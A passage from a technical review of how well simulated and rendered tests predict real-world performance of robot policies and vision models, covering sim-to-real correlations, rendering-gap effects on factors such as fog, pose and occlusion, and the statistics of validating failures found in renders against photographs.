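A simulation can sometimes rank policies well without copying any particular room. In *MolmoSpaces*, Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026) built more than 230,000 virtual indoor scenes and compared policies' simulated scores with published results from real robots. For picking up objects, the simulated scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.96 and a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with real scores from 752 tasks in RoboArena, a shared project in which laboratories test policies on their own robots. For opening and closing things such as drawers, the correlations were positive but more uncertain, because there were fewer real trials.

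Even for picking, the simulated margin between two policies could depend on the wording of the instruction, which has nothing to do with images. The policy π0.5 usually beat its predecessor π0 by 14 points, but the two came within 1 point of each other when Kim and colleagues phrased the instruction in words common in the policies' training data.

Nishizawa, Ohkawa and colleagues (2026), in *YUBI-Real2Sim*, compared two policies on each of three tasks in three scenes, with 20 real and 80 simulated trials per policy. The same policy did better in simulation and on the real robot in 8 of 9 comparisons, although the simulated success rates were off by 31 percentage points on average. With only nine comparisons, a 95% interval for the true rate of agreement would run from about 52% to nearly 100%, even if the comparisons were independent.

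In the one inversion, the task was to pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere:

| | Real robot | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| First policy | 40% (8 of 20) | 37.5% (30 of 80) |
| Second policy | 35% (7 of 20) | 73.75% (59 of 80) |

On real robots, the two policies differ by a single success. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −25 to +35 points, so the second policy could well be the better one, as it was in simulation. This result therefore does not prove a ranking failure.

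The sizes of the two margins are more informative than their signs. The first policy leads by 5 points in reality and trails by 36 in simulation, a differential gap of −41 points. Sampling error alone gives this figure a margin of about 33 points either way, so the simulation probably did favour the second policy, whichever of them is really better. (This is the most suspicious of nine comparisons, which weakens the evidence somewhat.)

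The same caution applies to agreements. In one of the eight, placing tape in a box, the policies succeeded 15 and 14 times out of 80 in simulation. One different outcome could have produced a tie, which the researchers count as a failure.

### Changing the images while the physics stays fixed

Two of these studies varied images and physics separately, so they give the best evidence on how much rendering itself matters. Li and colleagues tested six policies trained on data from real robots on three kinds of task. In one version of their simulator, they placed a photograph of the real background behind the simulated robot, copied real textures onto the objects and adjusted the arm's colours. In another, they randomised the scene's appearance many times and averaged the results.

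| Task | Correlation, matched images | Correlation, randomised images |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up a can | 0.976 | 0.960 |
| Moving one object near another | 0.855 | 0.887 |
| Opening and closing drawers | 0.942 | 0.486 |
| Average | 0.924 | 0.778 |

Making the images look like the real laboratory improved the correlation for the drawer task but made little difference for the other two.

Matching only part of the simulated scene to the real one could make the policy ranking less accurate than no matching at all. With three policies on the drawer tasks, rank violation was 0.087 with no matching, 0.050 with everything matched, and 0.142 when the background and drawers matched but the robot arm did not. Li and colleagues suspect that policies have trouble with scenes whose parts look inconsistent. Octo-Base never succeeded at picking up the can with the original simulated arm, but succeeded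 29.3% of the time with one of the recoloured arms. RT-1-X was much less sensitive to the arm's appearance, so the arm's colour can change the gap between the two policies' simulated success rates.

Less accurate physics had a comparable effect. When the researchers kept the matched images but made the simulated joints respond less accurately, rank violation for picking up the can rose from 0.031 to 0.070 with one group of settings and to 0.100 with another.

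Nishizawa and colleagues changed only the background. They reconstructed each scene with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a place as many small coloured blobs fitted to photographs. They then cut holes in the ceiling, added floating specks or warped the look of the table, while keeping the robot, the objects and the physics the same. Five of the six edits reduced agreement from 8 of 9 comparisons to 7. The comparison lost was always the one about tape, where the two policies had been almost level. But one of the holes produced a large gap, changing 15 successes against 14 into 1 against 9. The ceiling is irrelevant to placing tape in a box, but it appears in the images from the wide-angle cameras on the robot's wrists.

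Image-quality scores did not help Nishizawa and colleagues identify unreliable simulations. They tested five methods that used these scores to predict whether a simulation's ranking would agree with the real one. The methods were right in 28 to 32 of 45 cases, while assuming that every ranking was reliable would have been right in 35.

### Improving agreement with real data

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three existing simulators, using five recent vision-language-action policies on up to nine tabletop tasks. It ranks the policies separately under changes to the scene's appearance, the layout, the wording of the instruction and the objects. The average Spearman correlation with the rankings on real robots was 0.40 for SIMPLER (Li and colleagues), 0.58 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM. VLA-Arena and REALM both ranked π0.5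 first under all four kinds of change, which matched the real result for three of them.

The researchers then gave each policy a little extra training in REALM before testing it there, which raised the average correlation from 0.70 to 0.875. Their explanation is that a policy without this training loses points in simulation because the simulator is unfamiliar, and some policies lose more than others. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With twenty, the policies seemed to memorise the simulated tasks, and their sensitivity to the changes matched their real-world sensitivity less well than with no extra training.

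These gains rest on small samples. The real rankings used five trials for each combination of policy, task and kind of change. They also covered only five policies, so swapping two neighbours in the ranking moves the Spearman correlation by 0.1. The scores also come from adapted copies of the policies, which may differ from the versions a developer intends to release.

Across these studies, agreement between simulated and real results improved when researchers removed physical behaviour that policies could exploit, matched the camera and the robot's movements to the real ones, made the whole scene look consistent, or adapted the policies lightly to the simulator. Agreement also looked better when the policies differed widely in quality or when researchers pooled easy and hard tasks, but neither helps anyone choose between two good policies.

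Most of the genuine improvements require real-world data. Li and colleagues needed photographs of the laboratory and recordings of the robot's movements, though they did not adjust the simulator to fit the policies' real scores. Kadian and colleagues did adjust their simulator to fit real results, using 405 real runs that took about 40 hours. The number of demonstrations in the 2026 recipe also looks best only when compared with real results. An audit is no longer simulation-only if it uses real results to tune its simulator or paired real tests to correct its scores.

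An auditor who reuses the tuned simulator without running real trials assumes that the new policy's gap between simulated and real performance resembles the gaps of the policies used for tuning. Kadian and colleagues found the sliding problem because their real robot stopped at walls instead of sliding along them. A tenth model that had learned to exploit a different flaw in the simulator could still score well there, and its simulated score would not reveal the flaw.

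## Does a factor that hurts on renders hurt on photographs?

Few researchers have varied the same factor on both renders and real images. Where they have, the factor acted in the same direction on both, but its effect was two to three times as large on real images. Most of the other evidence is indirect and comes from networks with a deliberately planted weakness, comparisons made only on renders, and a set of streets that one research group rendered twice.

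### Sign, size and comparison

Suppose rendered fog lowers a detector's accuracy by 45 points. The tester might conclude that real fog also lowers accuracy, which is a claim about the sign of the effect, or that it lowers accuracy by 45 points, which is a claim about its size. The tester might also compare effects, concluding that fog does more harm than dusk, or that it harms this detector more than a rival.

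These conclusions can come apart, as in this invented example:

| Change in accuracy (points) | Photographs | Renders |
|---|---|---|
| Detector J in fog | −20 | −45 |
| Detector J at dusk | −6 | −2 |
| Detector K in fog | −24 | −38 |

Each factor's effect has the same direction on renders and photographs, but a different size. Fog hurts J more than dusk does on both. But fog seems to hurt J more than K on renders, while it hurts K more on photographs.

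A change in the rendering gap can reverse the sign of an effect, as in the earlier fog example, and a weak effect is easier to reverse than a strong one. The size of an effect on renders matches its size on photographs only if the gap stays the same. Comparing two detectors requires the gap to change by a similar amount for both. If the detectors start from different scores, comparing their drops in points can also mislead, as explained in the log-odds example.

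The size of a factor's effect, and how it compares with the effects of other factors, also depends on how strongly the factor is applied. "Fog" can mean a haze or fog so thick that a driver can't see the next car, and a tester can make almost any factor look like the worst one by applying enough of it.

### A weakness planted in training

Researchers can check a rendered test without photographing anything by building a model with a known weakness. Ruiz, Kortylewski and colleagues (2021), in *Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models*, did this by removing training images. They started with about 491,000 photographs of faces and used software to estimate each face's yaw (how far it is turned to one side). On their yaw scale for the rendered faces, 0 is facing the camera, and −1 and +1 are full profiles.

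They trained three networks of the same kind: the normal network on all the photographs, network N on all but those with a yaw below −0.5, and network P on all but those with a yaw above +0.5. The two weakened networks, N and P, each had about 90% of the images.

For the test, the researchers rendered 25 artificial people with a 3D face model. They paired a frontal view of each person with a view of the same person at every yaw from −1 to +1. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the similarity of the two lists shows how confident it is that the images show the same person. Plotting the average similarity against yaw gives one curve per network. The area between two curves then measures how much similarity one network loses relative to the other:

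| Compared with the normal network | Yaw −1 to −0.5 | Yaw −0.5 to 0.5 | Yaw 0.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network N (no faces below −0.5) | 8.69 | 2.83 | 4.68 |
| Network P (no faces above +0.5) | 2.71 | 2.76 | 8.46 |

Each network does worst on the side where it lacked training images. Tests on renders therefore identified the correct side for both networks, even though they had learned only from photographs. This is good evidence that the direction of a pose effect can be the same on renders as on photographs, and that a comparison between networks can be too.

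Network N also appeared weak on its other side, even though its training set kept every image above +0.5. The area there is 4.68, more than half the area for network P's planted weakness. At a full profile on that side, network N's similarity was 0.10 lower than the normal network's, compared with 0.18 lower on the side with the missing images. Someone who didn't know how network N was trained would have reported a weakness on both sides.

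That report might have been correct. Faces are roughly symmetrical, so photographs of one profile may help a network recognise the other. But network P shows hardly any such spill-over (0.01 at the opposite profile), and symmetry doesn't explain why. Chance differences in training or something about the rendered faces could have contributed. Testing the networks on a matched set of photographs of real people turned to that side would settle the question, but the researchers didn't do this.

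The known answer therefore comes from the training data. It is reasonable to expect a network to do worse on a profile it never saw, but nobody measured how much worse these networks did on real profiles, so the test can't show whether a loss of 0.18 on renders is too large or too small.

Pose was also a favourable choice. Ruiz and colleagues explain in a supplement to their paper that software can measure head pose in a photograph and that pose means the same thing in a simulator. They say earlier researchers had neglected to check simulated failures against real data because doing so is so difficult. A factor such as skin texture has no single number that a tester could match between renders and photographs, so the success with yaw may not extend to other factors.

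### Counting only the objects a model recognised to begin with

*Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues, 2022) compares how well ConvNeXt and Swin cope with changes to a scene. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, which builds its answer from small filters applied across the image. Swin is a transformer, which lets patches of the image exchange information. The researchers paired five versions of each, so that the networks in a pair had nearly the same size and ImageNet accuracy.

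They rendered 272,000 images of 92 household objects in a kitchen, under 27 kinds of lighting. In separate sets of images, they rotated the object, moved the camera around it, raised the camera from table height to directly overhead, shrank the object, or slid another object in front of it.

Plain accuracy would have been a poor basis for comparison, because ConvNeXt did better on the renders in general. The "small" ConvNeXt was 0.1 points behind its Swin twin on ImageNet but 5.6 points ahead on the renders. To allow for this, the researchers chose an easy reference view for each factor and calculated what they call the proportion of correct conserved predictions:

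conserved score = scenes recognised in both the reference view and the changed view ÷ scenes recognised in the reference view

The conserved score excludes failures unrelated to the factor. Suppose a model recognises 90% of objects in photographs from the reference angle and 72% from above, and everything it recognises from above it also recognises from the reference angle. Its conserved score is 72 ÷ 90 = 80%. If poor meshes make half of the objects unrecognisable from any angle, the figures on renders might be 45% and 36%. The drop would then be 9 percentage points instead of 18, but the conserved score would still be 80%.

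Scoring each model only on the objects it recognises in the reference view doesn't remove errors that appear only in the changed view, such as a badly modelled lid that the camera sees only from above. It also means that each model is scored on a different set of objects. For example, one model might recognise 90 of 100 objects in the reference view, and a weaker model only the 70 easiest. If both still recognise 63 of those 70 from above, and the stronger model also recognises 9 of its other 20, the stronger model scores 72 ÷ 90 = 80% and the weaker one 63 ÷ 70 = 90%. The weaker model looks more robust because it isn't scored on the 20 harder objects. Scoring both on the 70 objects that both recognise in the reference view would give 90% each.

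In the actual study, this bias was probably small for the largest networks. With objects at full size, ConvNeXt had the right label among its top five guesses for 93.8% of scenes and Swin for 90.5%. If ConvNeXt recognised everything that Swin did, the scenes that only ConvNeXt recognised could shift its score by at most 3.5 points. The bias would also tend to work against ConvNeXt, so it probably doesn't explain ConvNeXt's leads, but it might explain part of a narrow lead by Swin.

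The conserved score also can't show that a factor helps. It can't exceed 100%, and it leaves out objects that a model gets wrong in the reference view and right in the changed one, so every factor either lowers the score or leaves it unchanged. In the study, Ruiz and colleagues found that placing an obstacle in the scene turned some of ConvNeXt's wrong answers into right ones. The score is suited to comparing models, but a tester who wants to know whether a factor helps or hurts should also count the answers that improve.

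By this measure, ConvNeXt was usually more robust to changes of viewpoint. From directly overhead, the best network, a large ConvNeXt, kept about 73% of its correct answers. ConvNeXt also did much better with small objects in three of the five pairs, and the other two were close. Swin did better in all five pairs when the obstacle hid the largest share of the object.

The researchers could compare only the occlusion result with real images. When they deleted random patches from ImageNet photographs, Swin again did better than ConvNeXt, slightly when less than half of the image was missing and clearly when more was. This supports the finding, but random holes differ from a stone bookend in front of a cup, and the researchers call patch removal a convenient stand-in that is not fully realistic. In their supplement, however, they write both that a later version, Swin V2, responds to occlusion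 almost exactly as Swin does and that Swin V2 is less robust to occlusion than ConvNeXt, which is the reverse of the main finding.

Ruiz and colleagues ran no such check for viewpoint and size, and they list the shortage of real data as a limitation. However, they briefly retrained the networks on the rendered objects and repeated the rotation test, with similar results. That makes it less likely that the unfamiliar look of the renders caused ConvNeXt's lead under rotation, though the test images were still renders.

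Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026) ran a newer and broader test in *MAPS*, varying nine factors of camera, light and background for 2,618 meshes from 560 ImageNet classes. They used regression to estimate how strongly each factor affected 20 networks. Modern convolutional networks and transformers were more similar in their sensitivities to each other than to older networks, so the age of a design seemed to matter more than its family.

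Camera distance and elevation caused the most failures in nearly all the networks. This ranking depends on the ranges that Galella and colleagues chose. Their farthest camera position was eight times as far away as their nearest, and a few long objects, such as a bullet train, covered very few pixels even at the nearest position. With a narrower range of distances, another factor might have come first. Before applying the ranking to photographs, an auditor would need to know how much distance, elevation and lighting vary in the photographs the model will process.

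### The same streets rendered twice

The Virtual KITTI clones show that the size of an effect can depend on the tracker. Gaidon and colleagues changed the weather, light and camera angle in their five cloned videos and ran both car trackers again. Fog lowered tracking accuracy by 45.2 points for the first tracker and 57.4 for the second. Rain lowered it by 7.8 and 12.0 points, and each change of light or camera angle lowered it by between 2 and 8.

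The rendered fog plausibly hurt tracking by hiding cars, as real fog does. The share of cars that the first tracker's detector found fell by 43 points, while the share of its detections that were correct rose by 1 point. This suggests that the detector was missing cars rather than mistaking odd-looking fog for them. That makes it easier to believe that real fog also hurts tracking, but not that it hurts by the same 45 points, since that figure depends on how thick the fog is.

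Gaidon and colleagues also concluded that the second tracker had adapted too closely to its sunny training videos, because it lost more accuracy than the first "under all conditions". In their figures, it lost more under only five of the seven changes. At sunset it lost slightly less than the first (6.3 points against 6.8), and with the camera turned 15 degrees to the left it lost clearly less (4.5 against 8.1).

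Cabon and colleagues ran the first tracking method through similar changes on both versions of the clones, which have the same cars, roads and movements. These are the changes in tracking accuracy, in points:

| Change to the scene | Older renders | Newer renders |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | −72.8 | −79.6 |
| Rain | −29.8 | −16.5 |
| Sunset | −7.5 | −2.5 |
| Morning | −6.4 | −0.9 |
| Overcast | −4.5 | −0.3 |
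| Camera 30° left | −3.2 | −2.7 |
| Camera 30° right | −3.1 | −1.3 |
| Camera 15° right | −1.3 | −1.1 |
| Camera 15° left | −0.5 | −1.1 |

All nine effects agree in sign, but their sizes often differ. Morning light lowers the score seven times as much in the older renders, and an overcast sky fifteen times as much. Across these results and the original experiment, simulated fog lowers the same tracking method's score by 45, 73 or 80 points, depending on the detector, the tracker's settings and the version of the clones.

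The order of the factors changes too. Fog and rain come first in both columns, but 9 of the 36 pairs of factors swap order, and all nine consist of a lighting change and a camera rotation. A developer using the older renders would have worked on lighting first, but the newer renders would have given little reason to do so.

Cabon and colleagues warn that the two versions are hard to compare because they implement the conditions very differently. "Morning" is not quite the same condition in both, so the table mixes a difference in rendering with a difference in the strength of the condition. An auditor comparing rendered mornings with real ones has the same problem. The newer images look more realistic, but without footage of these streets at sunrise, nobody can tell whether the real effect is closer to 0.9 points or 6.4.

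### Signs that changed with the renderer

The signs were less stable for other tasks. Cabon and colleagues ran the model that estimates distance from a single camera on both versions of the clones. For the second scene, a city road leading to a busy junction, its average relative error was:

| Condition | Older renders | Newer renders |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 15.7% | 22.6% |
| Morning | 18.4% | 21.3% |
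| Sunset | 18.9% | 16.2% |
| Overcast | 18.7% | 16.9% |
| Rain | 23.1% | 21.6% |
| Fog | 27.4% | 27.5% |

In the older renders, every change makes the model less accurate. In the newer ones, sunset, overcast skies, rain, morning light and turning the camera to the left all make it more accurate, and fog is the only one of the weather and lighting conditions that still makes it less accurate. Morning light is harmful by another measure, as it slightly raises the average error in metres in both versions. In the first scene, only one of nine changes reversed its effect, a 15-degree turn to the left.

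At least one of the two versions must have the wrong sign for any given real sunset on that road. The newer clone is more suspect because its clear-weather error is 22.6%, about twice the 10.8% on the real video. Something in the clear render seems to raise the model's error, and softer light may hide it, as fog hid the unrealistic buildings in the earlier example.

A similar reversal appears in semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. Fog lowered the score of a network trained on real streets by 18 to 31 points in four of the newer clones. In the fifth, a forest road, fog raised the score from 29.7 to 46.8, and rain raised it to 39.6. Averaging over the five scenes hides this exception, because the average score still falls by about 15 points in fog. The improvement might be real, since the forest video is full of hard shadows that fog would soften. But the network did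 so badly on the clear render of the forest that a fault in the rendered trees is just as plausible an explanation.

A simulator can also leave out an effect. Cabon and colleagues tested a second segmentation network that uses distances instead of colours. It scored practically the same in fog and in clear air because the software supplies exact distances whatever the weather, whereas a real depth sensor has to measure through the fog. These scores therefore don't show how well the network would work in real fog.

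### The same factor on renders and on real images

Sun and Zheng (2018), in *Dissecting Person Re-identification from the Viewpoint of Viewpoint*, came closest to a matched test. They studied how the direction a person faces affects re-identification, using 1,266 virtual people, each rendered from 36 directions. For comparison, they used Market-1203, a set of real pedestrian images with labels for eight directions.

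One experiment compared training a system only on side views with training it only on front and back views. Side views gave higher mean average precision, by 0.8 to 1.1 points on renders and 2.2 points on real images.

In another test, they removed the correct matches that faced nearly the same direction as the person in the query image, leaving only the harder matches. This lowered the score by about 1 point on one set of renders and about 3 points on real images, compared with removing matches at random.

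Both effects had the same direction on photographs as on renders, but were larger. One reason may be that the renders were too easy to show a large drop, since the system still scored 96.6% on them after losing the similar matches. When Sun and Zheng lowered the resolution of another set of renders, the drop almost doubled. The effect of viewpoint therefore depends on how difficult the rest of the scene is, and clean renders that vary only one factor may understate how much that factor hurts on cluttered photographs.

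Two agreements are weak evidence, since two coin tosses would match two given results a quarter of the time. Sun and Zheng also used separate systems, one trained and tested on renders and the other trained and tested on real images. Their result therefore concerns how viewpoint affects a method, while an auditor usually wants to know how it affects one finished model. Their best-known advice, to search with a side view of the person, comes only from renders, where the top result was the right person in about 94% of searches with side views and about 92% with front views.

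The drone dataset *Archangel* (Shen, Lee and colleagues, 2022) could be used to test whether the same factors hurt a trained model on renders and on real footage. The researchers filmed people standing, kneeling or lying down from a drone that circled them at recorded heights and distances, and rendered virtual people in the same poses from a wider range of positions. But they used the renders to train detectors, and tested the detectors only on real footage. In those tests, detectors trained on ordinary ground-level photographs were much better at finding people who were standing, and one whose results they broke down by position did fairly well at low altitude and failed higher up. It is still unknown whether tests on the renders would have predicted these results.

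Anyone who runs the missing half of the experiment will have to correct for the difference between the cameras. The virtual camera has a field of view of 22.5 degrees and the real one 45, so after the detector scales both images to the same width, a person at a given distance looks about twice as large in the render. Even if the rendering were perfect, a sweep over altitude would show the detector starting to fail at a greater height on renders than on photographs. Shen and colleagues suggest adjusting for the person's apparent size, which is possible because they recorded the camera settings.

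The size of the effect measured in simulated low light can also depend on one setting. *Making the Discrete Continuous* (2026) compares person detection in real dark images with detection in well-lit photographs darkened by software. It pairs people who take up a similar area of the image so that size doesn't distort the comparison. The simulation matched real darkness only if it also adjusted the gain, the amount by which a camera amplifies a weak signal. Without that adjustment, detection scores were consistently lower. Two other camera settings made very little difference.

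These images are edited photographs, not renders, but rendering has the same problem. When a real scene gets darker, the camera adjusts, so the photograph changes in more than one way. A tester who dims the virtual lamps without adjusting the virtual camera isolates the lighting change but produces an image that few real cameras would take.

### What is known about vision-language models

Studies of general-purpose vision-language models have so far compared real and synthetic images without changing the same single factor in both. *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (2025) comes closest because it tests the same visual attributes on natural and synthetic images. The models handled colour well on both, but their performance relative to each other was less consistent. The closed models GPT-4o and Claude stood out on natural images, while the open model Qwen2-VL-72B did well on synthetic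 ones. All three are now old, so the pattern may not hold for current systems.

*Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026) includes 50 photographs and 50 photorealistic renders of streets. The models' agreement scores were lower on the renders, but the models ranked in the same order. This result is about rankings, and an auditor can't infer from it how rain or darkness would affect any of the models. Ross and colleagues found lower scores on game-engine images, but those scenes also had unusual backgrounds, such as green marble, and objects of odd relative sizes, such as a rubber duck as big as a remote control. Either could have made the synthetic scenes harder.

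A direct test would require photographing and rendering each scene both in clear air and in fog.

The number of scenes needed depends on the claim. If fog changes whether the model is right in about a quarter of scenes, the effect measured on 100 pairs of photographs has a standard error of about 5 points, which is enough to establish the sign of a 20-point drop. Checking whether renders give the right size of drop takes more scenes, because the difference between the two effects is noisier than either one. With 100 scenes, its standard error is about 7 points if the errors on photographs and renders are independent. Showing that rendered fog exaggerates the loss by 10 points would take about 200 scenes, each photographed and rendered with and without fog, or 800 images for one model and one thickness of fog.

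## Do the worst poses and failing scenes recur in photographs?

When a render closely copies a real room and object, a model that fails on the render usually fails on a photograph of the same scene too. There is less evidence that a model that passes on the render will also pass on the photograph, and the least evidence that the worst pose in renders is also the worst in photographs.

### A scene, a region and the worst pose

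A tester who has rendered a mug from hundreds of angles and logged the failures might claim that the model fails in one exact scene, with the mug tilted 40 degrees on a particular table. The tester can check this with a single photograph of that scene. The tester might instead claim that the model does poorly across a region of poses, such as those where the camera looks down into the mug. Checking this takes photographs of a sample of poses from inside and outside the region. Finally, the tester might claim that one pose is the worst of all, which involves a comparison with every other pose.

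It is hard to identify the worst pose because the lowest of many noisy scores is partly low by chance. Suppose a model is 70% accurate on photographs of the mug from each of 36 angles, and is tested on 50 renders per angle. Even with a perfect renderer, each score has a standard error of about 6.5 points. The lowest of the 36 scores will be around 56% on average, although all the angles are equally hard.

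More renders reduce this kind of luck, but they don't remove rendering error. Suppose real accuracy varies between angles around 70% with a standard deviation of 7 points, and the rendering gap varies independently around zero with the same standard deviation. With unlimited renders per angle, the angle with the lowest rendered accuracy would score about 49%. The model would average about 60% on photographs from that angle, because half of the 21-point shortfall comes from the renderer. Its lowest accuracy on photographs from any angle would be about 55%, often at a different angle.

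A pose may score worst partly by chance, and a tester can correct for this by scoring it again on fresh renders. But if the mesh has a smear on its underside, the fresh renders will show it too. Averaging over neighbouring poses reduces the effect of a flaw that appears in only one of them, such as a stray highlight, but not of a smear visible from all of them.

### Eight objects rebuilt in a studio

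Leclerc and colleagues tested claims about exact scenes by rebuilding those scenes. They made a 3D model of a studio room, copying its shapes and materials from reference photographs and its lighting from a panoramic image. They also collected eight objects with closely matching meshes. They adjusted the surfaces of the scanned meshes by hand, because ordinary scanning cannot measure how metallic or reflective a surface is and tends to record reflections as part of the object's colour.

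They then rendered the objects in realistic positions and classified the images with ResNet-18. For each object, they chose five scenes that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong, and recreated all ten in the real room. They lined up the object for each photograph using a phone app that laid a translucent copy of the render, or just its edges, over the camera view.

In 68 of 80 scenes (85%), the classifier was either right on both the render and the photograph or wrong on both. If the scenes were independent, a 95% interval would run from about 76% to 91%. Agreement tended to be higher for objects with simple, non-metallic surfaces, such as the bowl, mug and sandal, than for metallic ones such as the hammer and drill. Leclerc and colleagues suggest that more careful work on the surfaces might raise agreement further, but say a larger study would have to confirm this.

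The 85% agreement is more meaningful because every object had equal numbers of passing and failing renders. If the renders were useless as predictors, agreement would be about 50%, however hard the photographs were. Without equal numbers, a model that passed 95% of renders and 95% of photographs would show about 90% agreement even if the two outcomes were unrelated. Having equal numbers for each object also prevents differences between objects from producing the agreement, since an object that the classifier always recognised in photographs would have matching results in only five of its ten scenes.

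The good result for the bowl also helps explain why the classifier had recognised far fewer bowls in renders on a plain white background than in ImageNet's photographs. If both tests used the same mesh, much of that difference probably came from the particular bowl and its poses rather than from the rendering.

The test covered one classifier in one room, with meshes the researchers had tuned by hand. An auditor who places a downloaded mesh in a generic kitchen scene should not expect the same agreement between renders and photographs.

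### What the renders miss

Leclerc and colleagues chose scenes by their outcome on renders, so they can estimate predictive values, which are how often a photograph fails when its render fails and how often it passes when its render passes. They can't directly estimate how many of the real failures the renders would have found, because that also depends on how common failures are.

Suppose both predictive values are 85%, and a model fails on 20% of renders. Out of 1,000 scenes:

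| | Photograph fails | Photograph passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Render fails | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| Render passes | 120 | 680 | 800 |
| Total | 290 | 710 | 1,000 |

The model fails on 29% of the photographs, compared with 20% of the renders. The renders flag 170 of the 290 real failures, or about 59%. Most flagged scenes fail in photographs too, but the other 120 real failures are in scenes that looked safe in the renders, because many more scenes looked safe than were flagged. If the model failed on only 5% of renders and the predictive values stayed the same, the renders would flag 23% of the real failures.

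The two values need not be equal, and the overall 85% allows quite different splits. With 40 failing and 40 passing renders, there were 12 disagreements:

| If the 12 disagreements were | Failing renders confirmed | Passing renders confirmed | Real failures flagged, if 20% of renders fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| all failing renders | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| half of each | 85% | 85% | 59% |
| all passing renders | 100% | 70% | 45% |

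On any of these splits, at least 70% of the flagged scenes fail in photographs, but anywhere from 0 to 30% of the unflagged scenes could fail. The test is therefore much stronger evidence that flagged scenes usually fail than that unflagged scenes are safe.

Leclerc and colleagues chart both predictive values for each object, but they calculate each value from only five photographs. One photograph changes the value by 20 percentage points, and even if all five confirm the prediction, the result is compatible with a true value as low as 48%. The values also apply to an object's other scenes only if the five scenes the researchers used were typical, and the paper doesn't describe them as randomly selected.

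To show that unflagged scenes are safe, an auditor has to photograph a random sample of them. If the sample has 60 photographs and the model passes on all of them, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the model fails in at most about 5% of unflagged scenes.

### Starting from photographs that fail

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, an older study, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) made the comparison in the other direction, from photographs to renders. They used 3D models of 30 objects, mostly vehicles and street furniture, to look for poses that fool image classifiers. To check whether such failures occur outside the renderer, they collected 150 internet photographs, five per object, that the classifier Inception-v3 had mislabelled. They then removed the object from each photograph with editing software and rendered their own 3D model in its place, in the same pose.

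For the mislabelled photographs that showed strange poses, such as an overturned bus, Inception-v3 also mislabelled 98.3% of the corresponding renders. For those that looked like ordinary ImageNet pictures, it mislabelled only about 55% of the renders.

These figures estimate the share of real failures that a rendered copy reproduces, which the studio test did not measure. They don't give a predictive value, because the researchers chose only photographs that failed. The 98.3% is also less impressive than it looks, since Inception-v3 failed on nearly every render in a strange pose anyway. For the median object, it labelled only 3.09% of randomly posed renders correctly.

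The 45% may also be partly a selection effect. A photograph of a bus in an ordinary pose may fail because of some incidental feature, such as glare on the windscreen or an unusual paint job. The copy is a different 3D bus without that feature, so it will tend to be easier. Selecting failed renders instead makes the photographs look easier.

Alcorn and colleagues also made 56 pairs, each with a photograph and a matching render, from photographs they had not selected for failure. The pairs covered 17 other objects for which they could find photographs of the exact make and model. Inception-v3 gave both images the same top label in 71% of the pairs. This test is stricter than checking whether the labels are both right or both wrong, because two wrong labels match only if they are the same.

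### Real streets and copies made from their labels

A researcher can avoid selecting failures by making a synthetic version of every image in a test set. Rosenzweig, Brito and colleagues (2021), in *Validation of Simulation-Based Testing*, did this for 500 Cityscapes street photographs. Each photograph has a hand-made label map, which records which pixels are road, car, person and so on. They used a generative model to turn each map into a realistic street image, so that each photograph had a synthetic counterpart with the same layout and the same correct label for every pixel.

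A segmentation network trained on real Cityscapes images was run on both the real and synthetic sets, and each image was scored by how well the predicted areas overlapped with the correct ones. Across images, the correlation between real and synthetic scores was 0.40. It was 0.46 in a larger set of 15,000 video frames labeled by other networks.

A correlation of 0.40 is too weak to reliably identify the worst scenes. If the scores followed a bell curve, only about 27% of the worst tenth of synthetic images would also be in the worst tenth of real ones, compared with 10% by chance. The correlations for cars and people were about 0.7, which would raise the overlap to about 47%. The correlation was low for sky, even though the network did well on sky in both sets, perhaps because difficulty varied little between images.

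Rosenzweig and colleagues also counted which other classes the network mistook each class for. Pavement, for example, tended to be mistaken for road or building. The mix of confusions differed between real and synthetic images, but less in the larger set and for large areas such as road, building and sky.

In a further test, they computed 35 measurements for each area that the network had marked out, such as its size and how uncertain the network was along its edge. They then trained a program to find simple rules for predicting from these measurements whether the input was real or synthetic. The rules were fairly accurate, and on average more accurate when the program used only areas that the network had got completely wrong. So the errors on synthetic streets often differed recognisably from those on real streets.

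The images came from a generative model, so the numbers don't apply directly to renders. The generator was also trained on Cityscapes, which may have made its images more like the network's training images than a graphics engine's would be. But it worked only from a label map, whereas Leclerc and colleagues could copy the room's lighting and the object's surface, which may be one reason their results agreed better with photographs.

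As a next step, Rosenzweig and colleagues propose using a simulator to produce label maps of rare events, such as a child running into the road, and the same generator to turn them into images. They generated 100 videos of random traffic scenes this way, and the network's average score on them was 0.196, about 0.07 lower than on the copies of the 500 photographs. These scenes have no matching photographs, so the lower score could mean that the scenes are harder or that the generator handled the simulator's maps less well.

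### Searching for faces that fail

Random testing wastes most of its renders on easy scenes, so testers often use a program that searches for failures. Ruiz and colleagues used one in the same study in which they planted weaknesses in face recognition networks. The network had to decide whether a frontal view and a profile view showed the same person, and it was 99.1% accurate on a standard set of real faces.

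The researchers first rendered 100 artificial people at random, varying 15 settings for head shape and 15 for skin texture. The network was right on 99% of them. Then they ran 100 searches. In each round, the program drew new settings near its current best guess, tested the network on the resulting face, and shifted its guess towards settings that made two views of the same face look less alike to the network. A search ended when it found a face that the network got wrong, or after 200 rounds. The paper reports an accuracy of 36% under this test.

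The 36% is the share of searches that ended without a failure, so it doesn't mean the network fails on 64% of any group of people. It is compatible with 99% accuracy on random faces. If 1% of random faces fail, 200 random tries will include at least one failure 87% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰), which is more often than the searches found one. The true failure rate is uncertain because the random test produced only one failure, but the drop from 99% to 36% comes from a change in what the researchers counted.

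In a harder version with 62 settings, including the angle of the head, the searches found 51 failing faces in 12,587 rounds, or about four per 1,000. Uniform random sampling found one failure in 1,000 samples. Ruiz and colleagues conclude that searching was about four times as efficient, but one failure is too few to support that ratio. When they drew the settings from a broad bell curve instead, they found about seven failures in 1,000, a higher rate than the searches, although some of those faces may have been more extreme.

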